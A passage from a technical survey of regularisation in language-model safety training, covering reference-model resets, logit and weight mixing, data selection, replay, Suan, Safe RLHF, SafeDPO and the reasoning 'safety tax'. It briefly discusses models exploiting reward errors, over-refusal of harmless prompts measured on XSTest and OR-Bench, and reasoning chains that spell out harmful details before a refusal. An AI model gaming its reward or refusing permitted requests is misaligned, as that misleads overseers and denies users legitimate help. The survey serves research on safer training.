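Chai did compare safety, by having the judges pick the safer of two answers to 200 HH prompts. They judged DualLoop-DPO safer than the model trained with a fixed β 83.3% of the time, but safer than the untrained model only 30.5% of the time. All the DPO variants lost to the untrained model. Because the training pairs were about general helpfulness, the result shows that the changing β limited a loss of safety, not that it helps a model learn to refuse. The HH tests of β-DPO and ε-DPO used data that includes harmlessness pairs, but measured general win rates. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* warns that ε-DPO may need additional safety measures.

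### Moving the reference model

At β = 0.1, a DPO pair has lost most of its influence on training once its log-ratio gap reaches 30 nats. If the developer then replaces the reference model with the trained model, the gap returns to zero and the pair's gradient weight returns to 0.5, so training can widen the gap by another 30 nats before the pair's influence fades again.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call this trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO. A hard update copies the model into the reference every τ steps, typically 512 in their task-specific experiments. A soft update blends the parameters after every step:

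$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

They often used α = 0.6. If the model moves steadily in one direction, a reference updated this way trails it by less than two steps. The pair weights then stay near 0.5, and the penalty hardly limits the total drift.

They argue that moving the reference helps with likelihood displacement. Once the probabilities of both stored responses start to fall, the loss flattens, which makes the fall hard to reverse, and resetting the reference restores some of the curvature. The evidence is mixed across model sizes. They compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 HH prompts at β = 0.05, which they had chosen for its balance of quality and drift. With soft updates, the 2.8-billion-parameter TR-DPO model won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4%, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 35.0% and lost 40.6%. With hard updates, TR-DPO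 won slightly more often than it lost at all three sizes tested.

They also had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for harmlessness and four other qualities. When both methods had moved equally far from the original model, and the distance was large, TR-DPO had a higher average score than DPO and tended to score better on harmlessness. Kumar and colleagues provide more direct evidence on safety. Their curriculum led to somewhat fewer unsafe answers when it also replaced the reference model between stages than when it only reordered the data.

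#### Resets in reinforcement learning

Resets serve a different purpose in long reinforcement learning runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term came to dominate the loss, so the model almost stopped changing. The solution was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimiser's running averages. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference at intervals, to prevent sudden changes while the model learns to give shorter answers.

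If a round of training reaches the optimum, it multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model is reset to the current model between rounds, the multiplier after i rounds is exp(ir/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also the solution for a single round with a penalty of β/i against the original model.

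If the original model answers a prompt safely 0.1% of the time, β is 0.5 and safe answers earn a reward of 1, the share of safe answers rises to 0.7% after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. Resets can therefore remove failures that a strong penalty would preserve. They also compound the reward's mistakes at the same rate, so a judge that gives higher scores for refusing harmless questions than for answering them does more damage with every round.

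Resets worked better than lowering β when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. GRPO with resets won 78.1% of comparisons, while GRPO with a fixed reference won 62.2%, and no fixed β they tried matched the resets. They argue that continuing to train after the reward levels off leads the model to flatter regions, where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate.

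Resets did not always help. They made no real difference to GRPO with the largest Qwen model in that experiment, and they hardly helped DPO. In a later test with individually tuned settings, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 52.8% with a fixed KL penalty and 49.2% with resets. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, gave 59.2%. None of these experiments measured safety.

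#### Why total drift needs its own measurement

After a reset, the training log records divergence from the new reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains in stages of increasing difficulty and describes the penalty's return to zero at each stage as an advantage. Resetting also means that a model can stay within a divergence limit in every stage and still end up far from where it started.

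Adding up the divergences measured at each stage can understate or overstate how far the model has moved from the original. Suppose a model's outputs follow a bell curve, and each of three stages moves the average by two standard deviations in the same direction. The divergence measured at each stage is 2 nats, for a sum of 6, but the divergence from the original model is 18 nats because it grows with the square of the distance. If a later stage reverses an earlier one, the sum is too high. Developers should keep a frozen copy of the original model and measure each checkpoint against it. They should also use the original model's scores as the baseline for capability tests, or small losses at each stage can add up unnoticed.

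### Mixing outputs after training

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to imitate a different β without another training run. The exponential solution for a penalty of β/λ is

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]^{\lambda}.$$

The solution for β itself shows that exp(r/β) is proportional to π*_β/π_ref. Substituting this removes the reward:

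$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x)^{\lambda}.$$

Normalising this would require a sum over every possible response, so the method applies the same mixture to one token at a time. It takes the two models' logits, the scores from which they calculate token probabilities, and samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda h_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

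Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. A λ of 0.5 approximates doubling β, and a λ of 2 approximates halving it. Suppose the next token is either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the probability of "Sorry" is 25% under the reference model and 90% under the trained one. Under the mixture, that probability is 63% at λ = 0.5 and 99.6% at λ = 2.

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum, which seldom happens in real runs, and mixing by token adds another approximation. Liu and colleagues therefore compared mixtures with retrained models. They trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, used λ to imitate β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and had another model judge answers to 1,000 prompts. The mixtures and the retrained models performed similarly, even when λ was above 1, and both sets of results showed that the original β was too high.

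Every token requires a pass through both models, which doubles decoding time and memory. This overhead matters little when searching for a good λ, because the developer can test many values and retrain only at the most promising ones.

The paper gives much less evidence on safety, only the responses to a single request for help with making a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 the answer contained disapproval but still gave a general overview, at λ = 1 it included a warning against the crime, and at λ = 10 it was incoherent. To plot a safety–capability frontier, a developer has to run the full set of tests at each λ. If a product lets users choose λ, they can turn off the safety training by setting λ to 0.

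*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) makes a model safer by mixing its logits with those of a separate safety-trained model, even if the two models tokenise text differently. Across five pairs of models, the average refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 25.9% to 76.4%, while average scores on GSM8K and a medical test each fell by 0.4 points. The refusal rate on harmless requests stayed below 27%, which is still high for many products. Most of the benefit came from mixing the first few tokens. Mixing only those tokens saves computation but leaves the original model to generate the rest of the answer alone.

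### Mixing weights after training

Developers can avoid the cost of running two models by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta_{\lambda}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

This produces one model that runs at the normal speed. Liu and colleagues found that the method worked, but less well than mixing logits. The exponential solution gives no guarantee here, because a model's outputs do not change in proportion to its parameters.

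*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested mixtures of base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. As the base model's share grew, safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and levelled off near the base model's score of roughly 43–60%. Scores on WMDP hardly changed, but WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so this does not show that the models still refused harmful requests. The paper also argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which is plausible, but averaging the parameters does not guarantee it.

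Even a small share of one model in a merge can have a large effect. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), researchers merged a misaligned model with others, and one strongly aligned partner removed the misaligned behaviour completely at a share of only 10%. That effect was beneficial, but it means that a developer cannot assume a 10% share of the reference model will reduce the safety gain by 10%. *AlignMerge* (2025) argues that plain averaging treats all directions of change alike, although some matter much more for alignment than others. It proposes restricting movement in those more important directions.

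The same paper describes "alignment soups", which average several fine-tuned checkpoints rather than a trained model and its reference. This can make a model more robust, but it provides no way to choose a point between the reference model and full safety training.

### When a fixed β is enough

For an ordinary DPO run on clean safety data, a fixed β from a sweep is usually enough. The per-batch and per-pair rules need little computation, but each adds its own settings, and none of the comparisons above shows a lower attack success rate at equal capability. If the training pairs vary widely in quality, developers should first remove the bad pairs and then see whether a changing β still helps. Pollanen's two-stage runs provide weak evidence that the effects of an earlier β can persist, so a schedule needs testing as a whole.

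An adaptive controller is worth using in PPO or GRPO when different seeds at the same β end at very different divergences, or when drift must be capped over a long run. Resets are useful when the penalty has stalled a run but the reward still tracks an independent judge's scores. If the reward no longer tracks those scores, a reset gives the model more room to exploit the reward.

Decoding-time realignment is most useful when training takes a lot of compute and testing takes little. One training run, tested at six values of λ, can replace most of the first round of a sweep, as long as the developer retrains and retests the chosen setting. Running both models in a product makes sense only if different users or tasks need different strengths. Weight averaging is a reasonable repair for a finished model that refuses slightly too much, when there is no budget for another run. The developer should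 try several shares of the reference model and apply the original acceptance rule to each, because even a small share may bring back unsafe answers.

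## Protecting capabilities without a stronger penalty

Regularisation strength is only one of the settings that determine how much capability a model loses in safety training. Developers can also choose gentler training pairs, replay ordinary text, apply the penalty to different prompts, change the loss or restrict how the weights move. These changes can preserve capabilities without the loss of safety that usually comes with a higher β, but few studies of them measured both capabilities and safety.

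### Choosing the training pairs

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published BALIGN, a method that scores every preference pair for three kinds of risk and trains only on the pairs with the lowest total. One score uses the reference margin, the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token under the reference model:

$$\Delta p=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x).$$

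A large positive margin means that the reference model already favours the preferred response, so training on the pair causes drift without teaching much. A large negative margin means that training has to overturn a strong existing preference. The risk score is

$$s=\alpha\max(0,-\Delta p)+(1-\alpha)\max(0,\Delta p).$$

Kim and colleagues set α to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a margin of +0.4 nats per token scores 0.3 and a margin of −0.4 scores 0.1.

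Another score rises with the difference in length between the two responses, because a large difference lets length dominate the training signal. The remaining score measures how much vocabulary the prompt and preferred response share with a sample of general-capability tasks, giving rarer words more weight. BALIGN rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds them, with a setting that can give similarity more weight.

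To test each score separately, the researchers sorted the pairs by that score and trained a model on each fifth. For reference margin, the loss of general capability rose from 0.08 points with the safest fifth to 3.48 with the riskiest. For length difference, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19 points. Vocabulary similarity hardly affected forgetting, although the researchers had argued that pairs with similar vocabulary would interfere with general skills. The alignment gain, however, fell from 3.80 points with the least similar fifth to 1.67 with the most similar.

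In the main harmlessness experiment, they ran DPO at β = 0.1 on Anthropic's 42,537 harmlessness pairs or on 5% of them. "Loss" and "gain" are forgetting (F) and alignment gain (R) as defined earlier, in points:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B loss | Llama-3.1-8B gain | Qwen2.5-7B loss | Qwen2.5-7B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 | 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 | 3.46 |
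| 5% chosen by Selective DPO | 5.41 | 10.53 | 3.42 | 8.91 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

Training Llama on a random 5% of the data removed four fifths of its capability loss and kept four fifths of its alignment gain. Most of the protection therefore came from training for about 50 steps instead of 1,000. BALIGN reduced the loss by a further 0.15 points, slightly more than solving one extra HumanEval problem would add to the five-test average. Llama's IFEval score fell slightly more with BALIGN than with the random selection.

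BALIGN's advantage in alignment is more convincing. On Llama, it gained 3.8 points more than the random selection. On Qwen, it kept all of the full dataset's gain, while the random selection lost more than half of it.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still damage a model's capabilities substantially. Selective DPO, a rival method unrelated to Dong's, keeps the pairs that auxiliary DPO models learn most easily. Training on the 5% of pairs it selected reduced Llama's capabilities as much as training on the full dataset did, perhaps because easy pairs often have large reference margins.

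Preference accuracy does not measure how often any of these models refused harmful requests. BALIGN could also discard pairs that safety training needs. A short refusal paired with a long harmful answer has a high length score, and a pair in which the reference model strongly favours the harmful answer has a high margin score. Developers who use BALIGN should check how many such pairs it keeps, especially for the types of harm that the reference model handles worst.

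Kim and colleagues also trained models at β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. They found that lower values generally favoured alignment while higher ones preserved capability, and they consider 0.1 a good balance. Across this range, BALIGN gave better combinations of alignment and capability than the other selection methods, though the paper shows the results only as a plot. This is the most direct evidence that better data can improve the trade-off at a given β, as far as preference accuracy can measure it.

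Scoring the pairs takes at most one pass of the reference model over the data. Early stopping takes even less compute. Before adopting a selection method, a developer can save ordinary DPO checkpoints after 50, 100 and 200 steps and run the full set of safety and capability tests on each.

### Replaying ordinary text

Replay means continuing to train on material that the model should not forget. The InstructGPT researchers added pretraining text to PPO by maximising

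$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}[\log\pi(x)],$$

where γ sets the weight of the replayed text. A likely reason why this worked better than raising β a hundredfold is coverage: the pretraining text exercised many skills that the training prompts did not. Replay did not remove the alignment tax entirely, however. The largest model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

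Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its pretraining data. They can instead have the reference model answer a varied set of ordinary prompts and mix those answers into the training data. On average, this gives the same gradient as a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) for those prompts. The explicit penalty gets more information from each example because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, while training on the answers uses only the token the reference model sampled.

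In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared replay with a KL penalty on a related problem, protecting a model's good behaviour while it learns something else. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which also made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They tried to limit the misbehaviour to medical questions by using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

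Mixing these examples into the training data made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty computed on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Azarbal and colleagues report that separate work on the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing.

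A reader of the post by Azarbal and colleagues was surprised by the size of the difference. He argued that if the replayed answers come from the reference model, a KL penalty should act much like replay with a higher weight. The difference could arise because the answers came from elsewhere, or because the model memorised 300 examples without retaining the broader behaviour those examples were meant to represent. The team saw this kind of overfitting, and a larger and more varied set of safety examples also worked better.

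The protection can be narrow. In another experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at arithmetic but also became more likely to agree with false claims, including claims about capital cities and medicine. Adding examples that corrected users about capital cities did not prevent this on greatest-common-divisor questions, and only corrections about greatest common divisors did.

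The same pattern appeared in a toy task in which a model chose a colour from a trigger word and a point in space. Changing the rule for words describing positive emotions reduced accuracy on every other category to zero. Replaying a single food word restored accuracy on that word but not on other food words. Replaying five words from one category also partly restored accuracy on other categories.

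These results suggest that developers doing safety fine-tuning should replay examples of every skill they want to keep, because a few translation prompts may protect translation but not code. The analogy is limited because Azarbal and colleagues were preserving good behaviour rather than capabilities.

### Choosing the prompts for the penalty

Developers normally apply the KL penalty to the safety prompts, where they want the model to change. Suppose safe answers earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. Raising refusals of a harmful prompt from 10% to 100% then increases the average reward by 0.9, but at β = 0.5 it adds a penalty of at least 1.15. A penalty on translation prompts would be zero as long as the translations stayed the same.

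A developer could therefore use a fairly low β on the safety pairs and add a separate penalty on ordinary prompts:

$$L=L_{\text{safety}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ordinary}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big].$$

Both models then have to process the extra prompts at each step. In reinforcement learning, some penalty should remain on the safety prompts because it also discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward. The ordinary set should include harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Otherwise, the model could start refusing them without anyone noticing.

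The results are less clear when the penalty applies to the new task's prompts. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned already safe models on harmless tasks and measured how much safety the models lost. They compared six training objectives on the same tasks, with training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. One objective added a KL penalty on the task prompts, with a coefficient of 0.001.

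Plain supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K made the model agree more with narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic statements in personality questions at the largest budgets. With the KL penalty, its answers did not change significantly at any budget.

The KL penalty did not also protect refusals. Averaged over five jailbreaks and all training budgets, the attack success rate was 11.5% with the penalty, the highest of the six objectives, compared with 8.5% for plain supervised fine-tuning. The 95% intervals do not overlap. Vennemeyer and colleagues write in their summary that KL regularisation substantially reduces vulnerability, but that claim fits their results for one jailbreak at larger budgets better than it fits this average. On the other three datasets, all six objectives had similar averages.

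One possible explanation is that a penalty on arithmetic prompts does little to preserve the model's responses to jailbreaks. The coefficient was also so small that one nat of divergence added only 0.001 to the loss. The penalty's visible effect on the personality test is therefore surprising, and the study did not check it by varying the coefficient.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) had the lowest average attack success rate on GSM8K, at 6.8%. It adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. Its training pairs contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones, which gave it safety information that plain supervised fine-tuning lacked. ORPO also lost capability, and at 800,000 tokens it reached 60.0% accuracy on GSM8K with an attack success rate of 8.7%. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model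 does not learn to show it unasked, reached 73.5% with an attack success rate of 9.3%.

### Penalising drift on each response

DPO's loss allows likelihood displacement, because it depends only on how the two responses move relative to each other. Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa published in September 2026, instead penalises movement in each response separately. Its loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(d+\tau)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right),$$

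where d is the preferred response's lead, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and τ is a constant that they set to 1.

The first term does not involve the reference model. It gives each pair a weight of σ(−d − τ), which falls to about 0.05 once the preferred response leads by 2 nats. A pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has little influence from the start. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however well the reference model ranks it.

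The second term pulls each response back towards its reference probability, whether that probability has risen or fallen. The strength of the pull is

$$\beta\left|\,\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)-\frac{1}{2}\,\right|,$$

which never exceeds β/2. At β = 0.1, the pull can be at most 0.05, so it cannot stop training from correcting a pair that the reference model ranks badly wrong.

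To see what this means for single pairs, suppose that the two log-probabilities can move independently and training continues until the forces balance. The table gives the preferred response's lead in nats, with β = 0.1 for each method. DPO has no balance point when the labels never disagree, so its column shows the lead at which a pair's weight has fallen to about 0.05:

| Lead under the reference model | Suan | IPO | DPO |
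|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | −5 | 20 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 30 |
| +10 | 10 | 15 | 40 |

Suan corrects the pair that the reference model ranked wrongly and leaves the well-ranked pair almost unchanged. IPO shifts every pair by 5 nats towards the preferred response, which is too little to change the ranking in the first row, so the harmful response stays ahead there. DPO also corrects the first pair, but it makes large changes to pairs that needed no correction.

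Suan uses total log-probability, which could cause problems when refusals are much shorter than the harmful answers they are paired with. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 20-token refusal starts 280 nats ahead of a 300-token harmful answer. Suan would then give the pair almost no weight, even if the model usually complies with the request. Developers with such pairs should check the pairs' starting weights.

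The DPO and IPO results described earlier come from the same comparison as Suan's. These are the averages over Cherednichenko and Klypa's eight models:

| Training | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench refusals | AlpacaEval quality (1–5) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.93 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.30 | 58.3% |
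| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.15 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.37 | 57.7% |

Suan refused harmless prompts about as often as IPO and had less than half of IPO's attack success rate. However, its attack success rate on HarmBench was higher than DPO's in all eight families, and more than twice as high on average. A developer whose limit for attack success is 5% would have to reject the average Suan model, despite its better answers. Suan also did not always preserve knowledge. It lowered Mistral's score on ARC-Challenge from 78.7% to 66.8%, a larger loss than DPO caused.

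The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and ran the other methods with their default settings. They chose τ by scoring Llama-3.1 on AlpacaEval, XSTest and a set of malicious instructions, then used all three again in the final comparison.

Their β sweep on Llama-3.1 partly addresses this concern, because it tested DPO, SafeDPO and Suan over the same range of values. DPO's collapse at 0.01, mentioned earlier, came from this sweep. Raising β steadily reduced Suan's drift from the reference model, and Suan scored better than DPO and SafeDPO on helpfulness and over-refusal at every value. But β has a different meaning in Suan's loss, so equal values do not imply equal regularisation. A fairer test would tune every method and compare capabilities at the same attack success rate.

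Suan takes about as much compute to run as DPO and needs no additional labels. Its main practical advantage may be that β behaves predictably in a sweep, but so far only its designers have shown this, and only on one model.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

A single preference label can mix two judgements. Annotators may prefer a harmful answer because it is more useful, and training then teaches the model to be useful at the expense of safety. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles this with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It maximises the reward, minus the usual KL penalty, subject to

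$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\leq\hat C,$$

where c is the cost of a response and Ĉ is the limit that the developer sets. During training, the algorithm subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Developers therefore choose an acceptable level of harm rather than a fixed exchange rate between harm and helpfulness, and β remains a separate control on drift.

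An average limit permits some bad answers if the others are safe enough. Suppose unsafe answers cost 8, safe ones cost −2 and the limit is 0. A model that answers unsafely 20% of the time meets that limit exactly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start instead from the stricter requirement that unsafe responses have no probability at all. Their method needs no reward or cost model, only a label on each response that marks it as safe or unsafe. Before training, it changes the pairs as follows:

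- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two change places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Training then uses the DPO loss, with an optional safety margin Δ for pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta m-\Delta).$$

In theory, the margin does not change the optimum, because the optimum already gives unsafe responses zero probability at any β. In a finite run, though, the margin moves the model further from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a log-ratio gap of 30 nats without a margin and 130 nats with a margin of 10. A large margin may therefore undo the protection of a high β. SafeDPO reports high safety at every margin from 0 to 20 but reduced helpfulness at 50, so starting at zero is the more cautious choice.

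In their human evaluation, five annotators rated answers to 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The supervised model that both started from scored 0.43 and 0.868. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable when a model stops answering harmful questions, so XSTest gives a better idea of unnecessary refusals:

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
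|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing pairs with unsafe preferred responses did little for safety. Ordinary DPO improved much more when the researchers used labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and it came close to Safe RLHF on both measures. The test used so few prompts that the differences between those two methods are within noise. Much of the benefit on this test may therefore come from the harmlessness labels rather than from the cost limit.

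SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF, so its perfect safety score came with more over-refusal. The main experiments did not test general skills such as mathematics or code. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's comparison, SafeDPO had the lowest answer quality and MMLU score of all the methods. Their training settings differed and they did not tune SafeDPO, but the results show that its safety labels do not guarantee that a model keeps its capabilities.

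### Restricting changes to the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to each chosen weight matrix:

$$W=W_0+\frac{a}{r}BA.$$

Here r is the rank and a is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, which is 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. This saves a lot of memory and limits the directions in which the matrix can change. It doesn't limit the size of the change, so even a small adapter can move a model far from its reference.

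Recent experiments show that adapters alone do not prevent damage. Cherednichenko and Klypa used rank-16 adapters in every run, including the DPO runs with severe over-refusal. Vennemeyer and colleagues also used rank 16 throughout and still saw safety and personality change with longer training. Neither study compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which might have done more damage. Adapters do make a change easy to undo, because the developer can remove the adapter or scale it down, which amounts to the weight interpolation described earlier.

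Some methods restrict the adapter further. Safe LoRA takes a finished adapter and projects its changes onto directions derived from the difference between a base model and its aligned version. O-LoRA trains adapters for different tasks in directions at right angles to one another. Azarbal and colleagues tested both as ways to protect alignment. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the medical experiment and poorly in the sycophancy experiment, and they left O-LoRA out of their plots because it performed too poorly. However, Safe LoRA can repair a model after training without another training run.

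Gradient projection works on each training step instead. If g is the gradient of the safety loss and h is the gradient on the data to protect, the developer replaces g with

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^{2}}\,h.$$

Suppose g = (2, 2) and h = (1, 3). The projected gradient is (1.2, −0.4), which is at right angles to h. A very small step in that direction improves the safety loss without changing the loss on the protected data.

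Real steps are larger, so the protected loss can still change. Adam also rescales each parameter's update after the projection, so the final step is no longer exactly at right angles to h. The method needs a second gradient at every step and protects only the skills that the chosen data represents.

In Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, gradient projection achieved the best combination of arithmetic skill and resistance to false claims, though the intervals were wide even with six seeds. In the medical experiment, the KL penalty and DPO did best. Kim and colleagues tested OGS, a related method from 2026, which selects training examples whose gradients are at right angles to those of general tasks. Training on the 5% of harmlessness pairs that OGS selected lowered Llama's capability score by 1.62 points and raised its safety score by 6.17. A random 5% did better on both measures.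 OGS was designed for supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, which may explain the poor result.

### Comparing the options

| Approach | How it limits damage | Extra cost | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps or pairs | Less total drift | None | Effect on refusals of harmful requests |
| BALIGN | Removes pairs likely to cause drift | One pass over the data | Effect on refusals of harmful requests |
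| Replay | Keeps training old skills | Extra text in each batch | Few recent tests in safety training |
| KL penalty on ordinary prompts | Penalises only unwanted drift | Both models process extra prompts | Untested here for capabilities in safety training |
| Suan | Penalises drift on each response | About the same as DPO | Comparison with well-tuned rivals |
| Safe RLHF | Separates harm from helpfulness | Two scoring models and new answers | General skills |
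| SafeDPO | Reorders pairs by safety | Safety labels | Damage to capabilities under other settings |
| Low-rank adapters | Limit the directions of change | None; they save memory | Comparison with full fine-tuning |
| Gradient projection | Removes conflicting parts of each step | A second gradient per step | Wide intervals and few tests |

For most DPO runs, it makes sense to start by checking the labels and testing earlier checkpoints, since both take little effort and need no new loss. If general skills still suffer, replay or a KL penalty on ordinary prompts is the most direct fix, because the developer can choose prompts that cover the affected skills. Suan is worth testing when DPO causes too much over-refusal and IPO leaves the model too unsafe. Safe RLHF's extra models are easier to justify when the developer already runs PPO and needs an adjustable limit on harm.

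Any of these changes can alter the best value of β. For example, cutting the data to 5% also cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 20, unless the developer makes more passes over the data. A β that was needed to restrain the longer run may then be too high, so the developer should repeat at least a short sweep over β with the new data or loss.

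## Safety training of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often using thousands of tokens. Much of its accuracy depends on this chain of thought, so safety training can lower its scores without removing any knowledge. A typical safety example consists of a harmful request, a sentence or two of reasoning and a refusal. A model trained on a thousand of these learns to refuse, but it may also learn to reason only briefly about everything else.

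KL divergence increases very little when training shortens a model's thoughts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 4,000 chance of ending its thought at each token, and training raises that chance to 1 in 400. The average thought shrinks from 4,000 tokens to 400, but the divergence is only 0.0035 nats per token, or 1.4 nats over an average 400-token thought. At β = 0.1, GRPO's penalty for this would be 0.00035. Developers should therefore log the length of the model's thoughts on ordinary problems before and after training.

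The chain of thought also has to be safe. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAVeR²* that a model can set out the harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much safety training reduces reasoning ability. They fine-tuned three reasoning models derived from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's answers. Each model was trained for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal has the same short thought before each refusal, while the second dataset, a sample of SafeChain, has long chains of thought written by a larger DeepSeek model.

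They tested reasoning on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
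| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal removed nearly all the unsafe answers but left the model worse on every test than it was before reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered its test scores by 7 points on average and removed half of the unsafe answers.

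The other two models also lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8 points without making the model safer. It lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point and modestly reduced its unsafe answers, from 50.7% to 42.1%. With 198 questions, a difference of less than about 10 points between two models could be noise, so the GPQA losses from SafeChain are much less certain than those from DirectRefusal.

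All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, with no reference model and no KL penalty. They show that safety training can greatly reduce a reasoning model's accuracy, but they do not test the effect of β. The accuracy scores also do not distinguish between thinking too briefly, refusing to answer and reasoning badly.

### Safety data in the model's own words

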